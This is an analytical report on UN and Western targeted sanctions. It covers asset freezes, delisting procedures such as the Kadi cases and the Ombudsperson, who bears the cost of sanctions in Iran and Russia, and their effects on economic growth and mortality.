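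The last of these is the hardest to counter. Most of the cash Iraq collected from smuggling and surcharges belonged to the state, so a freeze on Saddam Hussein's personal accounts would not have covered it. Freezing the state's accounts as well would make the measure more like an embargo.

### What the freeze on the minister reaches

The minister's house and farmland are out of reach because, although the Council's order formally binds his own government too, he is part of that government. According to the Stockholm guidelines, a financial sanction affects only what a target keeps abroad. The table uses the invented figures to compare two versions of the freeze. In the careless version, the minister has warning and nobody looks into the cousin. In the careful version, the freeze takes the minister by surprise and investigators establish that he controls the company.

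| Asset ($ million) | Value | Careless freeze | Careful freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign bank account | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Company held through the cousin | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| House and farmland at home | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | **8** | **50** |

The same resolution could therefore freeze 13 percent or 83 percent of his wealth, depending on how quickly authorities act and how well they trace his assets. Neither figure includes property at home, which the freeze doesn't reach. Freezes therefore have most effect on elites who trust foreign banks more than their own, and anyone who expects to be listed has an incentive to bring his money home.

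### Listed without a hearing

A government minister would at least know why he was on the list, but many of the people the UN listed after 2001 did not. The freeze gave them no trial and no chance to answer the accusations. The Interlaken seminars included no formal discussion of listed people's rights, according to *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025), a paper prepared with Swiss government support. Officials had expected the targets to be senior politicians. A senior UN official recalled that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset".

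After the 11 September attacks, the Council's counter-terrorism committee rapidly added private individuals and charities to its list. A government could propose a name based on intelligence it would not share. Kruse (2005), in *Financial and economic sanctions*, blamed the low standard of evidence for undeserved freezes on some people and organisations. Swedish citizens of Somali origin were among those listed, and their case brought the issue into the Stockholm meetings. Others sued in Belgium, Britain, Canada, Italy, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

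The most important case was brought by Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN listed in October 2001 as an associate of Al-Qaida. The EU froze his assets because the UN required it to, and Kadi asked the EU courts to annul the freeze. A lower court refused in 2005, largely because it did not think it could review a measure the Security Council had ordered.

The European Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008. It held that an EU regulation must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN order, though it did not rule on the Council's resolution itself. Nobody had told Kadi the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and no court could check whether the freeze was justified. The court accepted that governments cannot warn people before the first freeze, because those people would move their money, but it required a statement of reasons afterwards and a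 real chance to contest them. It left Kadi's freeze in force for three months so that the EU could correct these failings.

The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept him on its list, and he sued again. The UN removed him from its own list in October 2012. In July 2013 the court ruled in *Kadi II* that the EU must be able to support at least one sufficiently detailed reason with evidence, and found that the reasons in his case were either too vague or unproven. Vogel also draws from *Kadi II* the rule that conduct sixteen years in the past is not enough by itself to justify a freeze.

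After the judgments, the Charter still obliged European governments to freeze a person's assets, but their own highest court might oblige them to unfreeze the same assets. According to Biersteker and van den Herik, officials feared that if Europe stopped carrying out binding resolutions, other countries would feel less bound by them.

Defenders of the UN system had a serious argument that intelligence agencies will not hand over their sources to a suspected financier of terrorism, and that a freeze that waits for a trial comes too late. They also argued that a freeze needs less proof than a conviction because it is preventive, not a punishment. That is easier to accept for a freeze of three months than for one of eleven years, the time Kadi spent on the UN list.

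### The Ombudsperson

In 2000, when the Council targeted Osama bin Laden by name, a listed person had no way to ask for removal. From 2002 he could ask the country where he lived or held citizenship to take up his case with the government that had proposed listing him. This did not help anyone whose own government wanted him on the list. In 2006 the Council set up the Focal Point, an office in the UN Secretariat that received requests directly and passed them to the right committee without judging them.

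In December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer for the counter-terrorism list. The Ombudsperson gathers information, hears the listed person's side and reports to the committee. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless all fifteen members agree to reject it. Before that, a single member could keep someone on the list. The members have never rejected such a recommendation.

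By September 2024 the process had produced decisions in 102 cases, of which 71 ended in removal and 31 in refusal, according to a UN Security Council report (2024). The removals took 66 people and 28 entities off the list. The test is whether a person belongs on the list now, so someone who has left Al-Qaida can come off it even if the original listing was sound. Wallensteen and his co-editors had urged the Council to respond quickly to such people, because sanctions are partly meant to change their behaviour.

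The Ombudsperson seems to have reduced court challenges to the UN counter-terrorism list. Biersteker and van den Herik counted 51 legal challenges to UN listings since 2000. Of the 18 begun before the office opened in 2010, 17 concerned the counter-terrorism list. All 17 challenges since 2017 have come from people and companies on other lists, who have no access to the Ombudsperson.

One of them was Aisha Gaddafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler. The EU's General Court annulled the EU's measures against her in 2021, and the EU lost its appeal in 2023. She also applied through the Focal Point, and in October 2023 the UN committee lifted her travel ban but left her assets frozen. Her case took years even though the new Libyan government supported her application.

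### Getting off the list in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the UN had sanctions on 864 individuals and entities, and 520 of them could not use the Ombudsperson. That July the Council strengthened the Focal Point with resolution 2744. The Focal Point can now spend up to four months collecting information from governments and experts, then two months in dialogue with the applicant, before it reports to the committee. Unlike the Ombudsperson, it cannot recommend an outcome, and the committee can refuse the request. Biersteker and van den Herik called this a significant step that still fell short of an independent review, and noted in January 2025 that the new procedure had not yet started.

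If a committee cannot agree on a Focal Point request, the name stays on the list, but if it cannot agree on an Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name, the name comes off. This difference matters more when the Council is divided. In 2026, a dispute over chairs left its sanctions committees working only "at a minimal level", according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

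The counter-terrorism list continues to change. Malanjum (2025), a report by the Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, covers the office's work up to March 2025. The office's mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. The committee removed a name after an Ombudsperson's review in June 2025, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025). The committee removed three more entries on 24 October 2026.

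UN listings have no expiry date. Vogel cites committee guidelines that provide for a review every year for the Central African Republic list and at least every three years for the counter-terrorism list. Biersteker and van den Herik nonetheless say that every UN procedure so far lacks periodic review, and they want the Council to make it a permanent practice. The EU's own sanctions lapse after six months or a year unless governments renew them. The EU courts have made renewal harder, for example by refusing to let the EU rely only on ten-year-old findings about an organisation that had since suffered a military defeat. Winning in court does not release the money at once, because the EU normally has two months and ten days to appeal or to adopt a new freeze with better reasons.

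Removal from the list does not always end the effects of a listing. Banks may treat a former listing as a sign of risk and keep refusing the person's business, and the UN cannot order them to take him back. Some governments had already imposed restrictions that the Council did not ask for. In Guinea-Bissau, for example, listed people could not stand for election.

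## What sanctions cost decision-makers, and who absorbed the loss

The freeze covered between 13 and 83 percent of the hypothetical minister's wealth. His final loss may be smaller, because his government may compensate him and pass the cost to taxpayers. Economists call the division of a cost among groups its *incidence*. They have measured it fairly well for firms and shareholders in Iran and Russia, but much less well for politicians.

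### How large a sanction has to be

Draca, Garred and colleagues (2022) use a small model in *On Target?* to show why it matters who bears the losses from sanctions. In the model, a political elite in the target country controls a policy and benefits from it. The sender imposes sanctions that reduce the country's income, and offers to lift them if the elite gives up the policy.

The elite cares about the whole country's income, perhaps from altruism or because it needs public support. But it weighs its own income α times as heavily as other people's, where α is greater than 1. If the elite bears a share β of the cost, it loses βy and everyone else loses (1 − β)y. As the elite sees it, the damage adds up to

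αβy + (1 − β)y

and it gives in when this is at least as large as b. The smallest sanction that works is therefore

y = b / (1 + (α − 1)β).

In an invented example with b = 10 and α = 5, the elite minds losing one dollar of its own as much as it minds the public losing five.

| Elite's share of the cost (β) | Total cost needed (y) | Elite loses | Everyone else loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
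| 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 7.14 | 0.71 | 6.43 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A sanction that falls entirely on decision-makers works at a cost of 2. If nine-tenths of the cost falls on other people, the sender has to do three and a half times as much damage. The sender also loses more, because larger sanctions usually reduce trade for both sides.

When β is 0.1, the elite loses only 0.71 and still gives in, because it also minds the 6.43 that others lose. That concern is an assumption, and without it the cost needed at β = 0.1 rises from 7.14 to 20. In Iraq the government seems to have found civilian hardship useful. If every dollar the public lost were worth 60 cents to the elite, no sanction with a β of 0.1 would work, however large, because the elite would gain more from the public's losses than it lost itself.

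Perfect targeting may not be possible either, because a freeze can only take assets that foreign governments can reach. Suppose the elite in the example has only 1.5 abroad. Losing all of it would count as 7.5 to the elite, short of the 10 needed, so the sender would have to make up the remaining 2.5 by hurting everyone else. Draca and colleagues acknowledge that the precise instruments may be too weak to change a policy even when a sender uses all of them.

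Some theorists go further and argue that hurting bystanders can work better than sparing them, because people who have lost nothing have little reason to turn on their rulers. The model leaves out this effect because its public can suffer but cannot act. Draca and colleagues, however, cite earlier research linking sanctions to anti-government activity and to leaders losing office.

### Iranian share prices and the Geneva deal

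To estimate β, researchers need to see what happens to the elite's own money. They have an unusual chance to do this in Iran, because two bodies that strongly influence its nuclear programme also own large businesses. One is the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that guards the 1979 revolution and owns firms in many industries. The other is Setad, a conglomerate controlled by Ali Khamenei as Supreme Leader.

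By 2012 the UN, the United States and the EU had combined asset freezes on particular Iranian firms and people with much broader measures. The EU had stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries messages between banks, had disconnected several Iranian banks. Draca and colleagues studied what happened when these sanctions seemed likely to end. If a firm's shares jump on news of sanctions relief, investors must think sanctions have been costing it money.

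Sanctions documents and shareholder records show that 50 companies on the Tehran Stock Exchange belonged wholly or partly to the IRGC or Setad, and 88 had no known tie to either. These counts leave out companies with distant or doubtful ties. They also leave out companies that supplied the nuclear programme, whose shares might move for other reasons.

In November 2013 Iran and six world powers reached an interim deal in Geneva. The timing suited the researchers because the news came while the stock exchange was closed. The exchange closed at noon on a Wednesday, and the final round of talks began that afternoon. Encouraging reports came out over the Iranian weekend, before trading resumed on Saturday, and the negotiators announced the deal early on Sunday, a few hours before the market opened.

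Over those two days, the elite-owned firms' shares rose 3.8 percentage points more than usual, and the unrelated firms' shares rose about 1.3 points more. The IRGC's and Setad's holdings gained about $465 million, with $240 million in six firms named directly in the sanctions documents and $225 million in the two bodies' stakes in the other 44.

The gap in returns between elite-owned and unrelated shares was wider than in any other two-day period from April 2012 to July 2015. It remained when Draca and colleagues compared firms in the same industry or of similar size. The gap reversed in November 2016, when Donald Trump, who opposed the nuclear deal, won the American presidency. Elite-owned shares then fell about 3 points below their usual return, and unrelated shares fell 1.7 points below theirs.

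A deal also makes war less likely, which alone could lift share prices. When betting-market odds of a US or Israeli airstrike on Iran rose, shares in Tehran fell, but elite-owned firms did not fall significantly more than the others. A lower risk of war therefore probably does not explain why elite-owned firms gained so much more in November 2013.

The IRGC and Setad owned about a tenth of the stock market by value. If the rest of the market rose as much as the unrelated firms did, the two bodies received a little over a fifth of the total gain, which gives a rough β of 0.22 for the stock market. In the invented example, that β would put the total cost needed at 5.3, of which other people would bear about 4.1.

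The true share could be higher or lower. Stock market data leave out households, who lived through a 7.4 percent fall in GDP and inflation above 25 percent in 2012. They also leave out most of what the elite owned. Reuters reporters estimated that Setad's property alone was worth $52 billion in 2008, so the $465 million reflects only a small part of the elite's holdings. Draca and colleagues estimated that full sanctions relief would be worth about $1.8 billion to the two bodies' listed shares, but this relies on strong assumptions about how much Trump's election changed the odds of relief.

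### Were the freezes or the trade bans responsible?

Investors in Tehran were betting that all the sanctions would end at once, so the jump in share prices does not show how much the freezes mattered apart from the broader bans. The best clue comes from Setad, because the US Treasury imposed sanctions on 37 firms in its network in June 2013. American officials later told Reuters that they had wanted to put pressure on Khamenei while the nuclear talks were stalled. Before the June sanctions, the share prices of Setad's firms responded to news about the negotiations no more than those of unrelated firms did, but afterwards they responded more.

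This suggests that the freeze added to the cost, but other evidence is less clear. Setad's shares did not move noticeably when the Treasury made its announcement, although investors may have expected it. In November 2013, firms partly owned by the IRGC or Setad gained nearly as much as the six that governments had named. The freezes may have hurt the partly owned firms indirectly, if foreign companies avoided anything connected with a listed owner, or the broad sanctions may have hurt all of these firms anyway. Draca and colleagues call the evidence on freezes "not conclusive".

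The losses of the unrelated firms are easier to explain. Those in sanctioned industries, such as carmaking and petrochemicals, tended to gain more from news of sanctions relief than those in other industries. Not all of these estimates were statistically significant, but they suggest that industry-wide bans caused some of the damage to firms that were not the intended targets.

The Iranian case is good evidence that asset freezes and bans together cost powerful people money, but only weak evidence of how much they would have lost from the freezes alone.

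### Iran's rich lost less than everyone else

An elite can lose money under sanctions and still become stronger at home. Phenomenal World's *Coercion and Inequality* (2023) tracks household spending in Iran over two decades. The share of spending by the richest 5 percent of households fell between 2007 and 2012, partly because the government was redistributing income. After 2012, when the United States cut Iranian banks off from the world financial system and blocked oil exports, their share began to rise, reaching 35 percent by 2020. The next 15 percent kept their share, while the remaining 80 percent lost some of theirs.

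Part of the explanation lies in manufacturing. Sanctions made foreign goods scarcer and Iranian exports more competitive, which gave manufacturers a chance to expand. They could not easily pay for new machinery, so they held down wages and got more out of each worker. Pay fell from an average of 24 percent of industrial value added in the 2000s to 14 percent in 2020. Profit margins at listed non-financial companies averaged 11 percent in the four years before March 2018 and 26 percent after Trump reimposed sanctions that year.

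This is consistent with the jump in share prices in 2013. In a country that earns 100, of which the elite gets 30, sanctions might cut the total to 80 while the elite's share rises to 35 percent, or 28. The elite loses 2 and everyone else loses 18, so β is 0.1. The elite would still welcome an end to the sanctions, but the people who might challenge it have become much poorer.

The spending figures have weaknesses as evidence about sanctions. The government also cut its spending, and Covid-19 struck in 2020. The top 5 percent's share that year was about the same as in the early 2000s, before most of the sanctions. Phenomenal World does not compare Iran with a similar country that was not sanctioned, so the figures cannot show how far the rich would have pulled ahead without sanctions. The top 5 percent also includes about a million households, very few of which have any say over nuclear policy.

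If sanctions caused part of the shift, the oil and banking restrictions were more likely responsible than the asset freezes, since freezing a few dozen named firms would hardly change the wages of a whole industrial workforce. The pattern also resembles what happened in Iraq, where the government profited from a programme meant to feed its people. The pattern is evidence against broad bans, but it doesn't establish that freezes would have hurt the elite more.

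### Russia after 2014

The Russian case is closer to a test of targeted sanctions on their own. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the EU sanctioned officials, businesspeople and companies but left most ordinary trade alone. They froze the assets of some people and companies. On other companies they imposed *sectoral* sanctions, which barred long-term Western lending and the supply of certain oil technology.

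In *The Sword and the Shield* (2017), Daniel Ahn, then an economist at the US State Department, and Rodney Ludema of Georgetown University worked out how the sanctions affected the companies. They matched the sanctions lists to business databases and found 584 targets, including companies in which a listed person was a large shareholder, manager or director. They followed 545 of these targets and their subsidiaries from 2012 to 2016 and compared them with about 78,000 other firms.

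The price of oil collapsed in 2014, so a before-and-after comparison would have counted losses that every oil company suffered as effects of sanctions. Ahn and Ludema instead compared the change at each sanctioned firm with the change at other firms in the same country and narrow industry. The table converts their estimates to percentages.

| How sanctions applied to the firm | Revenue | Assets | Staff |
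|---|---|---|---|
| All sanctioned firms | −26% | −50% | −35% |
| Freeze on a person with a role in the firm | −35% | −55% | −32% |
| Sectoral limits on borrowing and technology | −27% | −48% | −37% |
| Freeze on the firm itself | no significant loss | no significant loss | no significant loss |

Surprisingly, the firms subject to the strictest measure show no loss. Ahn and Ludema suggest that this is partly a problem of measurement. Most of those firms made weapons or were in finance, and foreign companies may have stopped dealing with those industries altogether. That would have hurt the comparison firms too, hiding the effect. When Ahn and Ludema compared firms across broader industries, they found a loss of about 16 percent of assets but still no loss of revenue.

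Freezes on individuals look more powerful in this table than they were for most of the people listed. The researchers could trace business ties for only 24 of the 128 people on the American list and 6 of the 149 on the European list. The rest were officials, legislators and militia commanders. The study does not measure what a freeze cost them, and if they kept no money abroad, it may have cost them nothing. The evidence therefore covers the leadership's business associates but not most of the people who decided to annex Crimea.

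Later versions of the study kept the main result. Ahn and Ludema (2019), in *The sword and the shield*, added that losses were greater in industries that relied on Western services. The journal version came out in 2020, and Ahn (2022), in *The Sword and the Shield*, still put the losses at a quarter of revenue, half of assets and a third of staff. Ahn (2021), in *The Real Russia 'Reset'*, notes that Western services had accounted for less than 1 percent of value added in the Russian economy. Losing them hurt because firms could not easily find financing and technology elsewhere, whereas Russia could always find another buyer for its oil.

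### How a government shields its firms

Some of the sanctioned companies hardly suffered because the Russian government protected them, a practice called *shielding*. Ahn and Ludema model it as a bargain. Sanctions raise a firm's costs by cutting it off from some foreign inputs, and the government offers the firm a contract for its output. An ordinary firm can refuse and sell to private customers, so it keeps its own profits and bears its own losses. A firm that the government badly needs cannot refuse, because the government would nationalise it. The government can therefore take all of that firm's profits, but it also has to cover the firm's losses to keep it open.

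In this model, the government takes on more of a firm's sanctions costs the more it needs that firm. The contract protects the firm's revenue but not its output, because higher costs still give the firm reason to produce less.

To test this, they combined three official Russian lists of firms important to national security, the economy or the banking system. Of the 374 "strategic" firms on these lists, 40 were under sanctions. These 40 showed no loss of revenue and no extra risk of closing, and their losses of assets and staff were about half as large as those of other sanctioned firms. These results roughly match the model's predictions.

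According to news reports, the Russian government protected Bank Rossiya, a sanctioned bank, by giving it the sole contract to service the country's $36 billion wholesale electricity market in April 2014, about a month after the first sanctions. VTB, another sanctioned bank, asked the state for $5.4 billion in capital to make up for its losses.

Estimates of the total cost vary much more than the estimates for each firm.

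| Version | Direct loss from sanctions | Cost of shielding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 1.4% of GDP | at least $13 billion | – |
| 2021 article | $95 billion (4.2% of GDP) | – | about $180 billion (8%) |
| 2022 slides | $95 billion (4.2% of GDP) | $77 billion | $173 billion (7.5%) |

The percentage losses per firm barely changed between 2017 and 2022, so the rise in the totals must come mostly from how the economists scaled those losses up to the whole economy. Ahn describes this step as a naive extrapolation. It could overstate the damage, because a sanctioned firm's customers may have moved to a Russian competitor, in which case Russia as a whole lost less than the firm did. The estimated losses per firm of a quarter, a half and a third are safer to rely on than any of the dollar totals.

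Ahn argues that a sanction can still work when the government shields firms from it. He quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1967 that a bullet is a good investment even if the enemy stops it with a bulletproof vest, provided the vest is expensive. On this view, senders should target strategic firms so that the government has to spend its own money rescuing them.

The pressure this puts on decision-makers depends on what the government gives up to pay for the rescue. Suppose sanctions cost a ruler's friend 10 million dollars and the treasury repays him in full. If the treasury then spends 10 million less on the army, the ruler loses something he values. If it cuts hospital spending instead, the public bears the loss, and β falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

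Ahn thinks the Russian public absorbed the loss through inflation, lower living standards and worse public services, while rich businesspeople became more dependent on the Kremlin for help. The firm data cannot confirm this because they do not include households, and falling oil prices hurt Russians at the same time. Ahn considers targeted sanctions smart and effective, but he finds the difference in final impact between targeted and broad sanctions "less obvious" because an authoritarian government can move the harm wherever it likes.

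### Sanctioned firms that did better than their rivals

Keerati, in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, studied the same American limits on long-term lending and found that sanctioned firms' assets shrank 29 percent less than those of unsanctioned firms in Russia.

The sanctions worked as intended at first, and the targets' borrowing in Western markets stopped almost completely. The targets were mostly large companies that had borrowed cheaply abroad, and they turned to Russian lenders. Their extra demand raised interest rates for everyone. During the crisis, banks also preferred to lend to big, resilient borrowers, many of which were under sanctions. Smaller firms that had always borrowed at home could no longer get enough credit and shrank more than the intended targets. Keerati estimates that the policy reduced Russian households' welfare by about 1 percent.

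Keerati judged that state support partly explained why the cost of sanctions shifted to bystanders, but could not fully account for it. This can therefore happen even in a country whose government makes no effort to shield anyone.

Keerati attributes the disagreement with Ahn and Ludema to their use of foreign companies in the comparison group, while his sample covers only businesses operating in Russia. That cannot be the full explanation, because Ahn and Ludema already adjusted for each firm's country and industry. They estimate that sectoral sanctions, which include the lending limits Keerati studied, reduced firms' assets by nearly half. Neither study fully explains why the results differ.

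Other research also suggests that the targets coped. The University of Florida (2023) reported that Ajai Gaur of Rutgers University and two colleagues compared 180 sanctioned Russian firms and hundreds of their subsidiaries with more than 36,000 others. Using revenue and staffing figures from 2011 to 2020, they found no long-term harm. Their data run four years longer than Ahn and Ludema's, so the sanctioned firms may have lost heavily at first and then recovered. Earlier work by Dzhamilya Nigmatulina found that the 2014 sanctions benefited the average target because government subsidies more than made up for the damage.

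A firm can also do well while its sanctioned owner does badly. If he has to sell his shares cheaply, the company may recover under its new owner, and a study of company accounts would show no loss. These studies are therefore better evidence on the limits of sanctioning companies than on the effects of freezing a person's bank account. Lending limits are also much milder than a freeze, since a firm that cannot sell bonds in New York can still pay its suppliers and collect from its customers.

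### Import bans after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments went much further and restricted trade in thousands of products. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, matched the rules of 35 sanctioning countries to Russian customs records. The banned combinations of product and country of origin had made up 36 percent of the value of Russia's imports before the war. These bans were much narrower than the embargo on Iraq, but they applied to whole categories of goods, whoever the buyer was.

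Imports of the banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 62 percent compared with other imports. Friendly countries such as China and Turkey sent about 150 percent more of the same products, nearly all of it made elsewhere and re-exported. This replaced only about half of the loss, and total imports of the banned products fell by 27 percent.

Russian companies that had imported the banned goods before the war lost 14 percent of their revenue compared with companies that had not, and they had not recovered by the end of 2023. In science and technology the loss was about 20 percent. Firms that bought from or sold to the affected companies also lost sales, even if they had never imported a banned product.

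Egorov and colleagues also looked for shielding and did not find it in government purchasing. The affected firms became less likely to win a state contract, and the annual value of their contracts fell by 31 percent. The government may have helped them in other ways, such as cheap loans or tax breaks, which contract records do not show. A government can also rescue a few dozen strategic firms more easily than everyone who used to buy German machine parts, so it may be harder to shield firms from a trade ban than from sanctions on named companies.

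That makes the import bans look stronger than the 2014 measures if the aim is to weaken industry, but it doesn't show that they cost decision-makers more. The study has data on companies but not on the wealth of their owners or of officials, and most of the firms that lost revenue presumably had no influence over the war. In the model's terms, y was large but β is unknown.

The bans were also least effective on some of the goods that mattered most to the government. Egorov and colleagues found that the bans had not reduced imports of critical components that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified in Russian weapons. Shipments of these parts from countries friendly to Russia rose.

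## What sanctions did to everyone else

The main promise of targeted sanctions was to spare most of the population, but the company records behind the Russian and Iranian estimates leave those people out. In 2001 the sanctions seemed to be sparing them, because Cortright and colleagues had found no serious humanitarian harm from any of the UN's targeted sanctions.

That was partly because many of the measures did very little. Five of the ten targeted cases were arms embargoes alone. Cortright and colleagues judged that these had little or no impact, even on the flow of weapons, so they were unlikely to block medicine. Financial restrictions appeared in only six cases, always alongside other measures, so it is impossible to tell from the record what a freeze did by itself.

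Angola is also hard to classify. Separate bans on the UNITA rebels' arms, oil, travel and diamonds added up to a nearly complete embargo on the territory they held, so Cortright and colleagues grouped Angola with the comprehensive cases when they compared success rates. If researchers reclassify targeted sanctions as comprehensive once their effects grow wide, the ones still counted as targeted will look harmless.

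The Targeted Sanctions Consortium later recorded humanitarian consequences in 39 percent of the UN's targeted sanctions episodes, though these consequences were not necessarily serious.

### Slower growth

*The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth* (Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2014) compares growth in years with and without sanctions in 68 countries from 1976 to 2012. It controls for war, repression and other conditions that slow growth, and sorts UN sanctions into three levels.

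| UN sanctions | What the level includes | Growth lost per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Arms embargoes, usually with travel bans or diplomatic sanctions | 1.7 |
| Moderate | Asset freezes, fuel embargoes, limits on trade in primary commodities | 3.4 |
| Severe | Embargoes on all or most economic activity | 5.3 |

On these estimates, sanctions short of an embargo harm the public less than an embargo does, but the harm is still considerable. The middle row doesn't show how much of that harm comes from freezes, because it groups a freeze on one general's account with a ban on selling fuel to his country.

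The top row is puzzling, since an arms embargo and a few travel bans stop hardly any trade. Neuenkirch and Neumeier suggest that sanctions stigmatise a country and frighten off investors and aid donors. If so, even freezing one person's assets could slow a whole economy. The estimate may also include damage from the wars that led to the embargoes. To check, Neuenkirch and Neumeier looked at 13 countries that escaped UN sanctions because a permanent member of the Council vetoed the measures, and found no fall in growth. But those 13 include France, Britain and China, which have little in common with the poor and war-torn countries that the Council usually sanctions.

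American sanctions cost much less, about 0.9 points a year, and the harsher ones did not do measurably more damage than the milder ones. A country that loses the American market can often trade with other countries.

The published version, *The impact of UN and US economic sanctions on GDP growth* (Neuenkirch and Neumeier 2015), widened the sample to 160 countries and found that UN sanctions reduced annual growth by more than 2 percentage points. According to the German economic research institute ifo (2023), this amounts to a 25 percent drop in output per person over ten years, compared with 13 percent for American sanctions. A steady loss of 2 points a year would come to only about 18 percent over the same period. The 2014 version found that the losses are largest at the start and then fade, which may explain the difference.

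*The Economic Effects of International Sanctions* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) makes a stricter comparison, between countries under sanctions and countries that had only been threatened with them, which are likely to have similar troubles. Income per person in the sanctioned countries fell by 2.8 percent in the first two years of sanctions and had not recovered three years after they ended. These countries had not been in decline beforehand, which is fairly good evidence that sanctions caused the fall.

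Most of that loss comes from the Cold War. Gutmann and colleagues think that later sanctions did less damage because more of them were targeted. This only weakly supports the reformers, because most Cold War sanctions in the data were American measures, not UN embargoes. Eleven countries, including Iraq, Haiti and Yugoslavia, also faced sanctions in every year with complete data. The method needs unsanctioned years for comparison, so the best-known embargoes contribute nothing to the estimated loss.

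Financial sanctions did the most harm of any type, reducing growth by about 1.2 percentage points a year. This category again includes both a freeze on a single person's assets and a ban on lending to an entire country.

Governments also protected military spending. Sanctions raised the military's share of public spending by about 2 percentage points on average, leaving a smaller share for everything else. The rise was clearest in democracies, where it reached about 5 points in the sixth year.

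Florian Neumeier of the ifo Institute said that sanctions regularly hit people in or near poverty hardest, and that the 2012 sanctions on Iran mainly affected the young and uneducated. *Inhumane diplomacy*, a review of 52 studies, describes severe effects on health, economic well-being, inequality and education, but notes that researchers have concentrated on extreme cases such as Iran and Iraq. Countries where sanctions had little effect may have been studied less.

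### Deaths across 152 countries

Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) linked unilateral sanctions, meaning American or European sanctions that do not accompany UN sanctions on the same country, to 564,258 deaths a year from 2012 to 2021 (95 percent interval 367,838 to 760,677). The central estimate is about 3.6 percent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries and close to some estimates of the yearly death toll from war.

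As with Iraq's excess deaths, nobody counted these people. The researchers estimated how much sanctions raise death rates, then calculated how many fewer people would have died without them. For example, they estimated that unilateral sanctions raise child mortality by about 7 percent. If 10,000 children under five died in a sanctioned country in one year, about 9,330 would have died without sanctions, and the model would attribute the other 670 deaths to sanctions.

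The 7 percent figure comes from data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. The calculation compares each country with itself over time and removes changes that affected every country in a given year, such as a new vaccine. It also adjusts for income, girls' schooling, democracy and war.

Governments tend to sanction countries that are already in trouble, so death rates there might have risen anyway. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to rule this out in four ways.

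1. They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones, a technique called entropy balancing.
2. They checked the timing. Mortality was not already rising in the three years before sanctions. Under economic sanctions, infant mortality was then about 6 percent higher in the first three years, 9 percent higher in the next three and more than 10 percent higher after that.
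3. They tested whether future sanctions predicted present deaths, as they would if rising death rates attracted sanctions. They did not.
4. They used votes in the UN General Assembly as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects the chance of sanctions but should not affect health directly. Washington and European governments seldom sanction countries that vote as they do. If countries that vote differently face more sanctions and also have higher mortality, sanctions are the likely link.

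The timing is the most persuasive of these, though a crisis could still have damaged health and provoked sanctions in the same year. The voting test is less reassuring because it implies that sanctions raise child mortality by about 30 percent, more than three times the main estimate. Countries that oppose the United States may differ in other ways that affect child mortality, or the sanctions that depend on voting may be unusually harmful. For unilateral sanctions, which produced the headline figure, the effect in this test was significant only for newborns and infants.

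Other choices could make the estimated toll too low. The calculation holds income constant, so it may miss deaths that sanctions cause by making people poorer. The published interval covers statistical error but not bias from such choices in either direction.

The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, funded the 2025 study, and Rodríguez has disclosed work as an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. An earlier estimate by Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs, that American sanctions on Venezuela caused more than 40,000 deaths in 2017 and 2018, drew strong criticism. Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* concluded that their method could not show what the sanctions had caused. That criticism does not apply to the 2025 study, which uses far more data and better methods.

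### Why the death toll does not compare freezes with embargoes

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* found no detectable effect of UN sanctions on mortality. Every new UN regime after 1994 has used targeted measures, but the results by type of sanction do not firmly establish that targeted sanctions avoid raising mortality. The ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

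| Type of sanction | Estimated rise in under-five mortality | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 7% | 3% to 11% |
| UN | 0% | −10% to 12% |
| Economic (any limit on trade or finance) | 8% | 3% to 13% |
| Non-economic (arms, military aid, travel and others) | 9% | 4% to 14% |

The range for UN sanctions is wide enough to include an effect larger than the estimate for unilateral ones. Rodríguez and colleagues likewise warn that the data do not rule out substantial harm from UN sanctions. The UN group also combines the embargo on Iraq with sanctions regimes that list a handful of people.

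The main estimates record only whether a country was under economic sanctions in a given year, so a freeze on one minister's assets and a ban on all trade both count as "yes". In the table, non-economic sanctions such as travel bans and arms embargoes appear to kill as many children as limits on trade and finance, which is a reason for caution in using it to choose a sanction. One reason for the similar estimates is that countries often face several sanctions at once. When the researchers put both types into the same calculation, each estimate fell to about 5 percent and the evidence for an effect of non-economic sanctions became borderline. Some of the remaining effect may come from conflicts that the controls for war do not fully capture.

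A direct comparison would require countries in similar circumstances, some under freezes alone and others under embargoes alone. The UN has imposed only three comprehensive embargoes since 1990, all before it turned to targeted measures.

The published replies have not settled the matter. Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond national resilience*, accept that sanctions cause deaths but point to earlier work by Gutmann and colleagues that found UN sanctions reduced life expectancy more than American ones. The review *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health* puts the reduction under UN sanctions at 1.2 to 1.4 years and links it largely to child mortality, cholera and lower public spending on health. Neuenkirch and Neumeier also found that UN sanctions reduced growth more than American ones, although the later growth study by Gutmann and colleagues attributed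 the losses mainly to American and financial sanctions. Finding no effect of UN sanctions on mortality is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

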